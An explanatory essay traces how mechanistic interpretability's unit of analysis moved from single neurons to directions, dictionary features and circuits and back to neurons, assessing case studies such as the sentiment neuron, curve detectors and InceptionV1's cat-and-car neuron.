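# How interpretability's basic unit of analysis shifted, and what each shift discarded

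## What a unit of analysis is, and how the choice changed from 2012 to 2026

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers the network multiplies by, adjusting them until the outputs are good. The people who designed the procedure end up with a working program that they cannot read. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain such programs, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies their internal computation as well as their inputs and outputs.

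The unit of analysis is the part or pattern that a study sets out to explain. It might be one hidden number, a pattern across thousands of hidden numbers, or a group of components that carry out a task together. A network does not come with its parts marked, so a researcher must decide what counts as a part before writing "this part detects cars". Researchers have changed their preferred unit several times since 2012, and in 2026 some of them went back to the one they had started with.

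*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, then test the descriptions. A mistake in the first step is hard to fix later, because if a part mixes two unrelated jobs, any short description of it will be wrong, and a failed test will not show whether the description or the choice of part was at fault. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the network's learned parameters in place of the program file. A reverse engineer has to find which stretches of memory hold a variable before working out what the variable is for.

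Some researchers work in the other direction. They start with a concept, a property that people can name, such as "car" or "past tense", and search the network for whatever corresponds to it. They still have to decide what would count as a match. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating that decision as a hypothesis, and they give evidence both for and against looking for single neurons. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding every cell that was individually selective, so a study of selective cells alone would have missed information about the task. In artificial networks, however, researchers have found single neurons with a nameable meaning and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them.

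### The parts of a transformer

Most current work is on transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a layer that receives the vectors h does this:

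h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each layer only adds to a token's vector, the vector at any depth equals its starting value plus everything the earlier layers added. (A rescaling step between layers complicates this a little.) Researchers can therefore ask how much a given component contributed.

Attn stands for a set of attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. For each position, a head computes three short vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the positions it may draw on, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. For example, a head at the word "it" might fetch information from the noun that "it" refers to.

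The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ converts the residual-stream vector into a much longer list of numbers, σ acts on each number separately, and W₂ converts the list back to the original length. b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets. A neuron is one entry in the long list, and its activation is that entry's value after σ. One row of W₁ determines what drives the neuron, and one column of W₂ determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also uses "neuron" in this sense. In the gated MLP layers common in newer models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or negative.

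A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, or of residual-stream coordinates, that a researcher takes to stand for a concept. The researcher measures how strongly the concept is present by multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results, which is called projection. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, with weight one on itself and zero on everything else.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to explain why a neuron's direction might deserve more attention than any other. Suppose we scramble the coordinates of a space such as the residual stream with an invertible matrix, then undo the scrambling in the weights that come next. The model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something else, so the original coordinates weren't special. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because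 σ acts on each neuron separately and would give a different result on scrambled values. The architecture therefore gives a reason to treat neurons as natural units, but it doesn't guarantee that any concept lines up with one.

A dictionary feature is one entry in a learned list of directions. Researchers obtain the list by training a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries. The list can have far more entries than the vector has dimensions.

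A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out one computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components or representational units as nodes and the flow of information as edges. Some researchers look for the smallest circuit that reproduces a whole ability, such as comparing two numbers, over a set of test prompts. Others trace what led to the answer on a single prompt. Both approaches depend on a smaller unit for the nodes, which can be attention heads, whole MLP layers, neurons or dictionary features.

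Researchers use these terms much less consistently than the definitions suggest, especially "feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to any subspace of a representation, meaningful or not. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and also affect what the model does with that concept. Elhage and colleagues, whose work was among those that did most to move researchers away from neurons, still defined features in terms of neurons. They considered three definitions and worked with the third, on which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own.

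### Three concepts in two neurons

A layer with only two neurons might have to represent three concepts: car, dog and past tense. Each concept would have its own pair of activations.

- car: (1, 0)
- dog: (−1/2, √3/2), or about (−0.5, 0.87)
- past tense: (−1/2, −√3/2), or about (−0.5, −0.87)

The three pairs, drawn as arrows from a common point, are equally long and 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn triangles like this, among other arrangements, during training. When several concepts are present at once, their pairs add together. The table gives three descriptions of the same activations.

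| Present in the input | Neuron 1, neuron 2 | Projection onto car, dog, past tense | Dictionary: fewest entries, no negative amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 car |
| dog | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 1 dog |
| past tense | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 1 past tense |
| car and dog | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1 car + 1 dog |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | nothing |

The neuron column requires no assumptions, and it is complete because later layers receive only these two numbers. But the concepts are hard to see in them. Neuron 1 looks like a car detector if you check only its highest activations, and its value of −0.5 does not distinguish dog from past tense. Neuron 2 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to apparently unrelated things. Dog pushes its value up and past tense pushes it down, so a researcher who looked separately at its positive and negative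 extremes would find one concept at each end.

Projection gives a reading for each of the three concepts, provided the researcher already knows their directions, but the readings interfere with one another. A car alone gives readings of −0.5 for dog and for past tense, though neither is present. Setting negative readings to zero fixes that case but not the fourth row, where car and dog are both fully present and each reads only half its true strength.

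The dictionary column is correct in the fourth row because the method finds a few entries that add up to the activation instead of measuring each direction separately. This relies on the input containing few concepts. The three vectors sum to zero, so one unit each of car and dog produces exactly the same two activations as two units of each plus one of past tense. The method selects the first description because it uses fewer entries, and this is the wrong answer if the input contained all three concepts in those amounts. When all three are present in equal strength, they cancel completely, and no description can recover them.

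The choice of entries also matters. If the dictionary gains a fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87), the car-and-dog input needs only one entry instead of two. This is an improvement by the rule of fewest entries, but the new entry combines two concepts and hides that they are separate. Sharkey and colleagues cite such composed entries as one reason to doubt that a sparser description is always easier to interpret.

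The choice of unit also affects the results of ablation experiments, which switch a unit off to see what changes. When the input contains only a dog, switching off neuron 2 changes the activations to (−0.5, 0), which project 0.25 onto both the dog and past-tense directions. When the input contains only a car, the same ablation does nothing. But removing the dog direction from the car input lowers its reading for car from 1 to 0.75. Two careful researchers could therefore ablate "the dog unit" in this layer and disagree about whether cars depend on it, because one switched off neuron 2 and the other removed the dog direction.

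All three descriptions leave out how concepts are arranged. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that a plain sum of word vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". To distinguish these sentences, a representation must also encode which word fills which role, and a list of the concepts present does not include that.

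### From neurons to dictionaries and back

The question of whether one unit stands for one concept is older than deep learning. In the 1980s, connectionists modelled thought with small neural networks. They distinguished local representation, where each concept has its own unit, from distributed representation, where each concept is spread over many units. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky argued that concepts need not correspond to single units, and interpretability papers still cite them for this.

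The year 2012 is a convenient starting date because large image networks began to work well around then, and researchers started looking for neurons in them that matched recognisable things. The histories by Barez and colleagues, Sharkey and colleagues, and Tigges and colleagues can be combined into one sequence.

| Period of most new work | Unit | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | Neurons | Looked for the inputs that activate a single neuron; reported neurons for edges and object parts in images, and for quotation marks and brackets in text |
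| 2013–2019 | Directions | Did arithmetic on word vectors (king − man + woman ≈ queen); trained probes, simple classifiers that read a concept such as a part of speech from activations |
| 2019–2023 | Attention heads and circuits | Mapped attention weights; traced circuits of neurons in an image model (2020), then circuits of attention heads in language models |
| 2023–2024 | Dictionary features | Trained sparse autoencoders on small language models, and by mid-2024 on models with billions of parameters |
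| 2024–2025 | Circuits of learned units | Traced single answers through graphs whose nodes are dictionary features |
| 2026 | Neurons again | Traced circuits through MLP neurons; re-examined the case against neurons in current language models |

The periods overlap, and they mark where researchers focused, not when a method began or ended. Jeffrey Elman was already analysing a small language network in 1991 by finding the main directions in its hidden activations. Researchers kept studying neurons throughout the years of sparse autoencoders, and they never stopped using probes or steering (changing activations along a direction to alter what a model does). They built circuits from neurons in 2020, from attention heads in 2022, from dictionary features in 2024 and from neurons again in 2026, so circuits don't belong to a single stage and didn't replace any of these units.

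Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, name three observations that drove people away from neurons: single neurons fired on unrelated inputs, concepts seemed to change their representation from one layer to the next, and recalling one fact seemed to involve many neurons. The leading explanation for the unrelated inputs was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The hypothesis also accounts for the later move to learned dictionaries, because older methods for finding directions, such as principal component analysis, return at most as many directions as there are dimensions and so could not list three concepts in a layer of two neurons.

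Attention heads did not solve the problem. From 2019, critics questioned whether attention weights explained a model's output at all, and by 2023 researchers had found heads that performed several unrelated functions.

The earliest dated work in the return to neurons is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), which traced circuits directly on MLP neurons. In October, Cammarata, who had worked on the image-model circuits of 2020, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay arguing that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. The studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap followed in November.

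"Return" may be too strong a word for the field as a whole. Shone and Dunlap themselves note that most current tools use dictionary features, residual-stream directions or models that describe activations in ordinary language, and that few use neurons. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's large interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. Over the past year, the team has given that goal lower priority and moved towards research that can help with safety work now or within about 18 months.

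### Four fates of a finding

Each time the unit changed, published results about the old one remained. Suppose a team reported in 2016 that neuron 212 of a small language model detects years such as "1987". Four things could have happened to that result since then.

An earlier finding may have carried over, meaning that later evidence still supports it as originally stated. For example, another team might run the model on a million new sentences, find that neuron 212 is active on years and little else, and show that the model gets dates wrong when the neuron is turned off.

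The finding may have been restated in a new unit. For example, someone trains a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and finds a dictionary feature for years, to which neuron 212 and a dozen others contribute. It is still true that the layer represents years, but researchers no longer claim that one neuron does this alone.

A refuted finding is one that a later test showed to be wrong. The 2016 team used history articles, where nearly every four-digit number is a year, but the neuron fires just as strongly on invoices and postcodes.

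Alternatively, the team moved to a bigger model and a newer method, and nobody tested neuron 212 again. From outside, this looks much like refutation because papers stop citing the result in both cases, but nobody has shown that the neuron does not detect years.

A single paper can have several of these outcomes at once, because "detects years" combines different claims. Joshi and colleagues distinguish correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened on one particular input under a different intervention. Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. Neuron 212 might still correlate with years in every new dataset while an ablation shows that the model writes dates correctly without it. The correlation would then carry over, but the ablation would refute the claim that the model needs the neuron to write dates.

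## Case reports on single neurons, and the first controls

In medicine, a case report describes one patient in detail, usually because the case is striking. Much of the early evidence about neurons took the same form. A researcher found a neuron that seemed to detect cats, for example, showed what excited it and named it. Reports like this persuaded many people after 2012 that single neurons were worth studying. Two other reports, both from the same image model, later persuaded many of these people to give up studying single neurons.

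### Reading a neuron from what excites it

The simplest way to label a neuron is to run the network over a large collection of images or sentences, record the neuron's activation on each one, and look at the examples with the highest activations. This is quick and uses only real data. But if a neuron is active on 50,000 of a million images and the researcher looks at the top 20, the label rests on 0.04% of the images that activate it. Properties also occur together in real data. If all 20 photographs show cats on sofas, the neuron might be responding to cats, fur, sofas or indoor lighting.

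Feature visualisation is an attempt to pull such properties apart. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the neuron's activation. If a(x) is the activation on image x, each step is

x ← x + η ∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)]

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which to change the pixels to raise the bracketed quantity fastest, and η sets the step size. R penalizes images that look unlike photographs, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Without a constraint like this, the procedure tends to produce a kind of static that excites the neuron but that people can't interpret. Researchers also shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive small movements remain.

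*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats the resulting picture as causal evidence, because the procedure added everything in it to make the neuron fire more. This is a real advantage over a set of photographs, but a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the penalty also shapes the picture and the optimiser stops at whichever peak it reaches. Both limitations mattered for the cat-and-car neuron described below.

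### From the cat neuron to Spider-Man

The cat neuron that made the news in 2012 came from a Google network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained the network on 10 million unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos, then searched it for the neuron that best separated cat faces from other pictures. With the most favourable cut-off, that neuron classified about 75% of the test images correctly. Always answering "no cat" would have scored about 65%, because most of the images had no cat. The neuron carried information about cats, but it was a much weaker detector than its name suggests. The field soon moved to other architectures and left that neuron untested. The broader finding, that units selective for recognisable things can form without labels, carried over.

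The next famous example also came from training without labels. In work announced in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever trained an LSTM, a network that reads text in order and carries a running state forward. Its only task was to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A linear classifier that read the network's final state then set a record on a standard test of whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The classifier relied mostly on one of the network's 4,096 neurons. When the researchers held that neuron at a high or low value while the network wrote new reviews, the reviews came out positive or negative, respectively.

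Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the published weights and retrained the classifier, once without the sentiment neuron and once with only that neuron. The table gives the classifier's accuracy as a percentage.

| Test set | All neurons | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
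| Short film reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| Full-length IMDB reviews | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron cost less than one percentage point on every test set and slightly improved the result on one. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 neurons at random, trained a classifier on those, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of the random groups beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. This refutes the idea that the network kept nearly all of its information about sentiment in one place. (It also takes about a hundred ordinary neurons to match this one, which is some achievement for a single number.)

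When Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network, they again found a strongly predictive neuron, although its activation was high for negative reviews rather than positive ones as in the original. They did not repeat the writing experiment, so the causal claim remained untested. Their classifier could relearn after each deletion and find sentiment elsewhere in the state. Their results therefore show that the information was available in many places, but provide little evidence about which neurons the network itself used when it wrote.

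They also found a more practical problem. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence cut accuracy on the Treebank from 91.76% to 52.17%, barely better than guessing. A classifier that averaged the network's state over the whole sentence still scored 89.13%. The final state, where researchers had found the sentiment neuron, depended heavily on the sentence's last words.

Olah and colleagues set themselves a much higher standard of evidence. They worked on InceptionV1, an image classifier built by Google researchers in 2014. Each neuron in it is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. One early layer, mixed3b, has a family of ten neurons for curved lines, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article on this family, reports that they respond to curves regardless of brightness, texture and colour,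 and fire at only about 10% of positions.

The case for calling them curve detectors had seven parts. Feature visualisation produced curves, and the photographs that excited the neurons most contained curves. Artificial drawings of curves excited them too, but straight lines and sharp corners did not excite them strongly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response weakened as its neighbour's strengthened. The incoming weights could be read as a procedure for assembling a curve from smaller pieces, and the later neurons that used the output detected shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set the weights of new neurons by hand, following their own explanation, and these neurons behaved much like the originals.

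The hand-built version is the most impressive of these, because a vague or partly wrong explanation would probably not produce a working part. It doesn't rule out a rare second function, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. In 2024, researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family. The list of ten was therefore incomplete, but nobody has shown that its members detect something else. Olah and colleagues also suspected that similar detectors form in vision models generally, but the evidence for this was weaker at the time. They had seen such detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and described this evidence as anecdotal.

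Curves are also an easy case because anyone can draw one at a known angle. Comparable test images were much harder to make for the neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Neuron 244 in CLIP responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Neuroscientists had earlier reported human brain cells that responded to one person across photographs, drawings and the written name, and the resemblance attracted a lot of attention.

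The researchers also tried to exploit these neurons. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and the announcement quoted in *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* explains how forcing it to fire, by writing on the picture, could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. This is good evidence that CLIP links money symbols to piggy banks, but weaker evidence about this one neuron, because writing on a picture changes the activations of many neurons at once.

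### Four early controls

Naming a neuron after its strongest inputs tells us something about neurons only if other directions would not yield equally good names. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues checked this in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Using a handwritten-digit classifier and the image classifier AlexNet, they ranked held-out images by the activation of a single neuron, then by projection onto a random direction in the same layer. The top images for a random direction seemed to share a property just as often, such as digits with a similar stroke or animals in a similar pose. They concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for this kind of inspection, though they judged by eye and reported no score.

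Bau, Zhou and colleagues put a number on it in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the labelled regions. The score was the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, and a neuron counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. (That is a lenient threshold: a "lamp detector" could miss most lamp pixels and still qualify.)

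They then rotated the whole layer, replacing each of its 256 neurons with a random mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, and a linear classifier can do exactly as well afterwards, yet the rotated layer of AlexNet contained 80% fewer concept detectors. Judged by agreement with a fixed list of labels, then, neurons in this network are much better than random directions. The disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues probably comes from that list. A person looking at nine photographs can always come up with a description, such as "roundish thing on a dark background", that seems to fit but matches no label, so the warning about judging by eye still holds.

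Whether the network needs its readable neurons is a separate matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues studied it in 2018, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by ablating neurons in several image classifiers. They measured how selective each neuron was with an index,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. Selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost when they switched the neuron off. DeepMind (2018) summarised the result for a general audience: "cat neurons" are easier to interpret but no more important than confusing ones.

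Overall accuracy can hide serious damage to a single class. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, an ablation that cuts accuracy on one class from 80% to 40% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Later in 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much its removal lowers overall accuracy. But selectivity did predict which neurons mattered to particular classes, and removing those neurons seriously reduced accuracy on those classes. The original finding therefore held for average accuracy, but the popular version, that readable neurons matter little, did not.

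The last of the early controls varied the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit of BERT, an early transformer, in four collections of text. The top sentences within a collection often shared an obvious theme, but the theme often changed from one collection to another. Each collection covers only a small part of the sentences possible in English, so the sentences furthest out in any one direction may be a local cluster that happens to lie there. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) gives a milder example. One neuron seemed to detect "horse racing", but new contexts generated by researchers showed that it responded to racing in general.

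Later researchers paid uneven attention to these controls. In 2020, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that sceptics thought readable neurons were unimportant or misunderstood, and responded by citing thousands of hours spent looking at neurons. Their seven arguments do not include a comparison with random directions. Elhage and colleagues, who developed the theory of superposition, knew of the studies by Bau, by Morcos, and by Donnelly and Roegiest, since they cite all three. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline again in 2026.

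The BERT study had the oddest reception, because researchers took it as evidence against neurons in particular when it counted against reading any unit from its top examples in a single dataset. Shone and Dunlap correctly cite it among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for linear combinations of units, or directions, and their individual units were coordinates of BERT's running vector, not MLP neurons. Researchers still went on to label directions and dictionary features from their top examples.

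### A cat, a car and some dogs

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, usually written 4e:55, did the most to change people's minds. It responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common, but concluded that feature visualisation showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They also explained that such neurons would be a serious obstacle because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

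Olah and colleagues' other case was a circuit that begins with a neuron in layer mixed4c, which detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Its strongest connections to the next layer went to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, rather than to a better car detector. They inferred that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons to save space, which they called superposition. This would work as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together, because a later layer could still distinguish the two.

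Both examples continued to circulate outside the research literature. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* presents the cat-and-car neuron as the sort of puzzle that led to superposition theory. An introduction by AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, says that as far as anyone can tell, the neuron just happened to acquire two unrelated properties. Neither the neuron nor the circuit establishes the theory, however, because neurons could respond to unrelated things for other reasons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the observation that neurons respond this way from the hypothesis about why they do.

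Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks both cases were errors. His October 2026 essay also covers language models, but its argument starts with these two examples. The essay drew enthusiasm and sharp scepticism, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

On the new reading, 4e:55 detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team reached this reading. They constrained feature visualisation to follow the activations that real photographs produce, which removed much of the stray fur and whiskers. ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1, contains many cats and dogs, so optimising for any strong response easily produces animal textures. The team also looked at what suppressed the neuron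 most. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat excited it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it.

This is plausible, and it explains why the first reading went wrong. But it has a weakness familiar from Szegedy and colleagues, which is that a person who looks at a varied set of pictures can usually find something they share. The explanation also has to fit cat legs, which were on the original list. The round shapes add only limited support, because InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero before passing them on, so later layers cannot distinguish a strongly suppressed neuron from one that is merely off. The work on curve detectors suggests a better test. If the explanation is right, plain drawings of a V at different angles and widths should excite 4e:55, and cats or cars with the V edited out should not. Until such results are available, it is reasonable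 to say that the claim of "no shared feature" has lost its support but is not quite refuted.

Cammarata's case against the car circuit is stronger because the superposition reading made a specific prediction. If the network had hidden "car" in a set of dog neurons, some later part of the network would have to read that combination back out. Cammarata reports that nothing does. His team used automated research agents to trace signals and run ablations, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. They respond both to a car seen from the front and to a dog looking at the lens, and their signals then feed separate circuits for cars and dogs. As 高 explains, the old pictures of these neurons were full of dogs for the same reason that 4e:55 seemed to have whiskers.

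This account would fail if the neurons responded about as well to dogs in profile as to dogs face-on, or ignored other symmetrical things that face the camera, such as owls and alarm clocks. If it holds up, the original interpretation of the circuit is refuted. A large part of the field's change of direction rested on this one circuit, which nobody had replicated. Cammarata says it was the only such circuit that *Zoom In* showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no published second example.

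### What retraining says about the original network

InceptionV1's problem went beyond two odd neurons. Researchers could make sense of hardly any of its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, and he trained new networks to show this. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that he used ConvNeXt, a more modern design whose residual connections let information skip past a layer. He kept the training data the same and the number of parameters similar. In the new networks' last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

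These networks are good evidence that the jumble was avoidable. If it arose only because a model of this size has too few neurons for everything in ImageNet, a similar-sized model trained on the same photographs should have been a jumble too. The comparison is imperfect, because superposition depends on the number of neurons, and two designs with the same number of parameters can have very different numbers of neurons in a given layer. But the much smaller versions are also legible, which partly answers this objection.

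Results from a cleaner replacement network are much weaker evidence about what the neurons in the original were doing. ConvNeXt doesn't contain the original's neuron 4e:55. A neuron's label can change even when the same network is retrained. MIT CSAIL's page on the Network Dissection project shows a "dog" detector that became a "waterfall" detector when researchers retrained the model to recognise scenes. A cleaner replacement is compatible with any cause of the original's messiness that the new design fixes, and superposition could be one such cause.

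The comparison also changes both the network and the visualisation tools, since InceptionV1 was judged with old tools and ConvNeXt with new ones. 高 reports that the new tools made InceptionV1 considerably more readable. To separate the two effects, someone would have to rate both networks with both sets of tools, preferably without knowing which network a neuron came from.

Two of Cammarata's experiments stay closer to the original. In one, he cut layer mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information could not bypass it. Each of the 10 neurons was readable but broader than before, and a single neuron for curves and rings covered what the ten curve detectors had divided between them. If a shortage of neurons leads a network to combine unrelated concepts in one neuron, these 10 should have been hard to read.

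That is a clear result, though it may not be the hardest test for superposition. The theory predicts overlap mainly among concepts that rarely appear, and simple shapes appear in nearly every photograph. With only 10 neurons, keeping the most common shapes and dropping the rest would make sense whether or not the theory is right. Limiting a late layer in the same way would tell us more, because its concepts are rarer, such as fire engines and particular breeds of dog.

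In the other experiment, Cammarata retrained the original architecture without improvements. The deep layers came out messy again, which supports his view that the design is at fault. He then followed the least legible neurons he could find and concluded that each was "overgrowing locally" into neighbouring territory. These observations are more case reports, but they are the most direct evidence about the kind of mess found in InceptionV1.

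He calls this pattern of growth recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and then extends to related things, each of which may lead to others. The essay's example from a language model is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a visual example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to a dog standing in a field of the flowers and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers, the dog and the broccoli would call the neuron incoherent.

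A chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things if each step may go by colour, shape, sound, place or meaning, so the idea needs a test it could fail. Researchers can test it by saving copies of a network as it learns. If Cammarata is right, "do it yourself" should start to excite the neuron only after "diy" does, and new responses should keep appearing next to old ones. Arbitrary packing would produce responses with no intermediate step. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has watched neurons grow. A blind comparison would make this more convincing. Raters would see real sets of responses along with sets stitched together from unrelated neurons, to test whether they find good chains only for the real ones.

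Even if the idea is correct, it changes the explanation of a mixed neuron more than it removes the mixture. Anyone who labelled that neuron "iy" would still be surprised by "do it yourself". But if Cammarata is right, the surprises are related to what one already knows, so a patient researcher can find them by looking nearby.

A good case report can show that something exists, and sometimes that is enough. The curve detectors disproved the view that no neuron means anything, and a single confirmed example of a network storing a car in dog neurons would have proved that networks can do this. But researchers choose cases because they are memorable, so a collection of them doesn't show how common anything is. A close study of one neuron, such as the sentiment neuron, also won't reveal that a hundred others hold the same information.

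This also applies to the re-readings. Two corrected cases do not show how many other neurons have been misread, and there are plenty of candidates. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched systematically for the logical combination of concepts that best matched each neuron, such as "water but not blue", rather than picking out striking examples. In an image classifier, they found many neurons with abstract but coherent meanings and others that detected several unrelated things. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023) reports one neuron whose strongest images are of peacocks and vans, and another that responds to toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. The images for each of these neurons may also share a hidden shape or pose, but as far as the published record shows, no one has tested this.

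## Probing and steering experiments on directions

Researchers who study directions usually start with a concept, collect examples with and without it, and look for the direction that best separates them. This approach can handle a concept spread over a hundred neurons. But the search nearly always returns some direction, so how the researcher tests that direction matters a great deal.

### How researchers find and test a direction

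The simplest recipe is a difference of means. The researcher runs the network on, say, 100 true statements and 100 false ones, records the activation vector h at one layer each time, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

A linear probe learns its direction from the same examples. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weight vector w is the direction.

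These methods can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose the first coordinate holds the concept plus an unrelated disturbance, and the second holds the disturbance alone. The difference of means points along (1, 0). The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the disturbance. That probe reads the concept more accurately, but adding its direction to the activations also changes the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept.

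Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, mainly for image classifiers. They trained a probe to tell images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, and used its direction v. They then measured whether a small step along v would raise the network's score f for a class such as zebra:

S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v

The gradient is taken with respect to the activations, and the final score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Training on any two sets of images yields some direction, so the researchers repeated it with many different random sets and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

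Steering and erasure change the activations themselves. If v̂ is v scaled to length one, the operations are

steering: h ← h + αv

erasure: h ← h − (v̂·h)v̂

These tests matter because a network can carry information that it never uses. Suppose two numbers in a layer both record whether a review is positive, but the next layer uses only one of them. A probe on the unused number would be perfectly accurate, yet erasing that number would not change the model's output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two claims. A concept y is linearly decodable from a layer's activation vector h if, for some weights W and bias b, Wh + b predicts y with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses the concept if a specified change to h produces the matching change in its output. Each claim holds only for a particular model,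 layer, concept and set of inputs.

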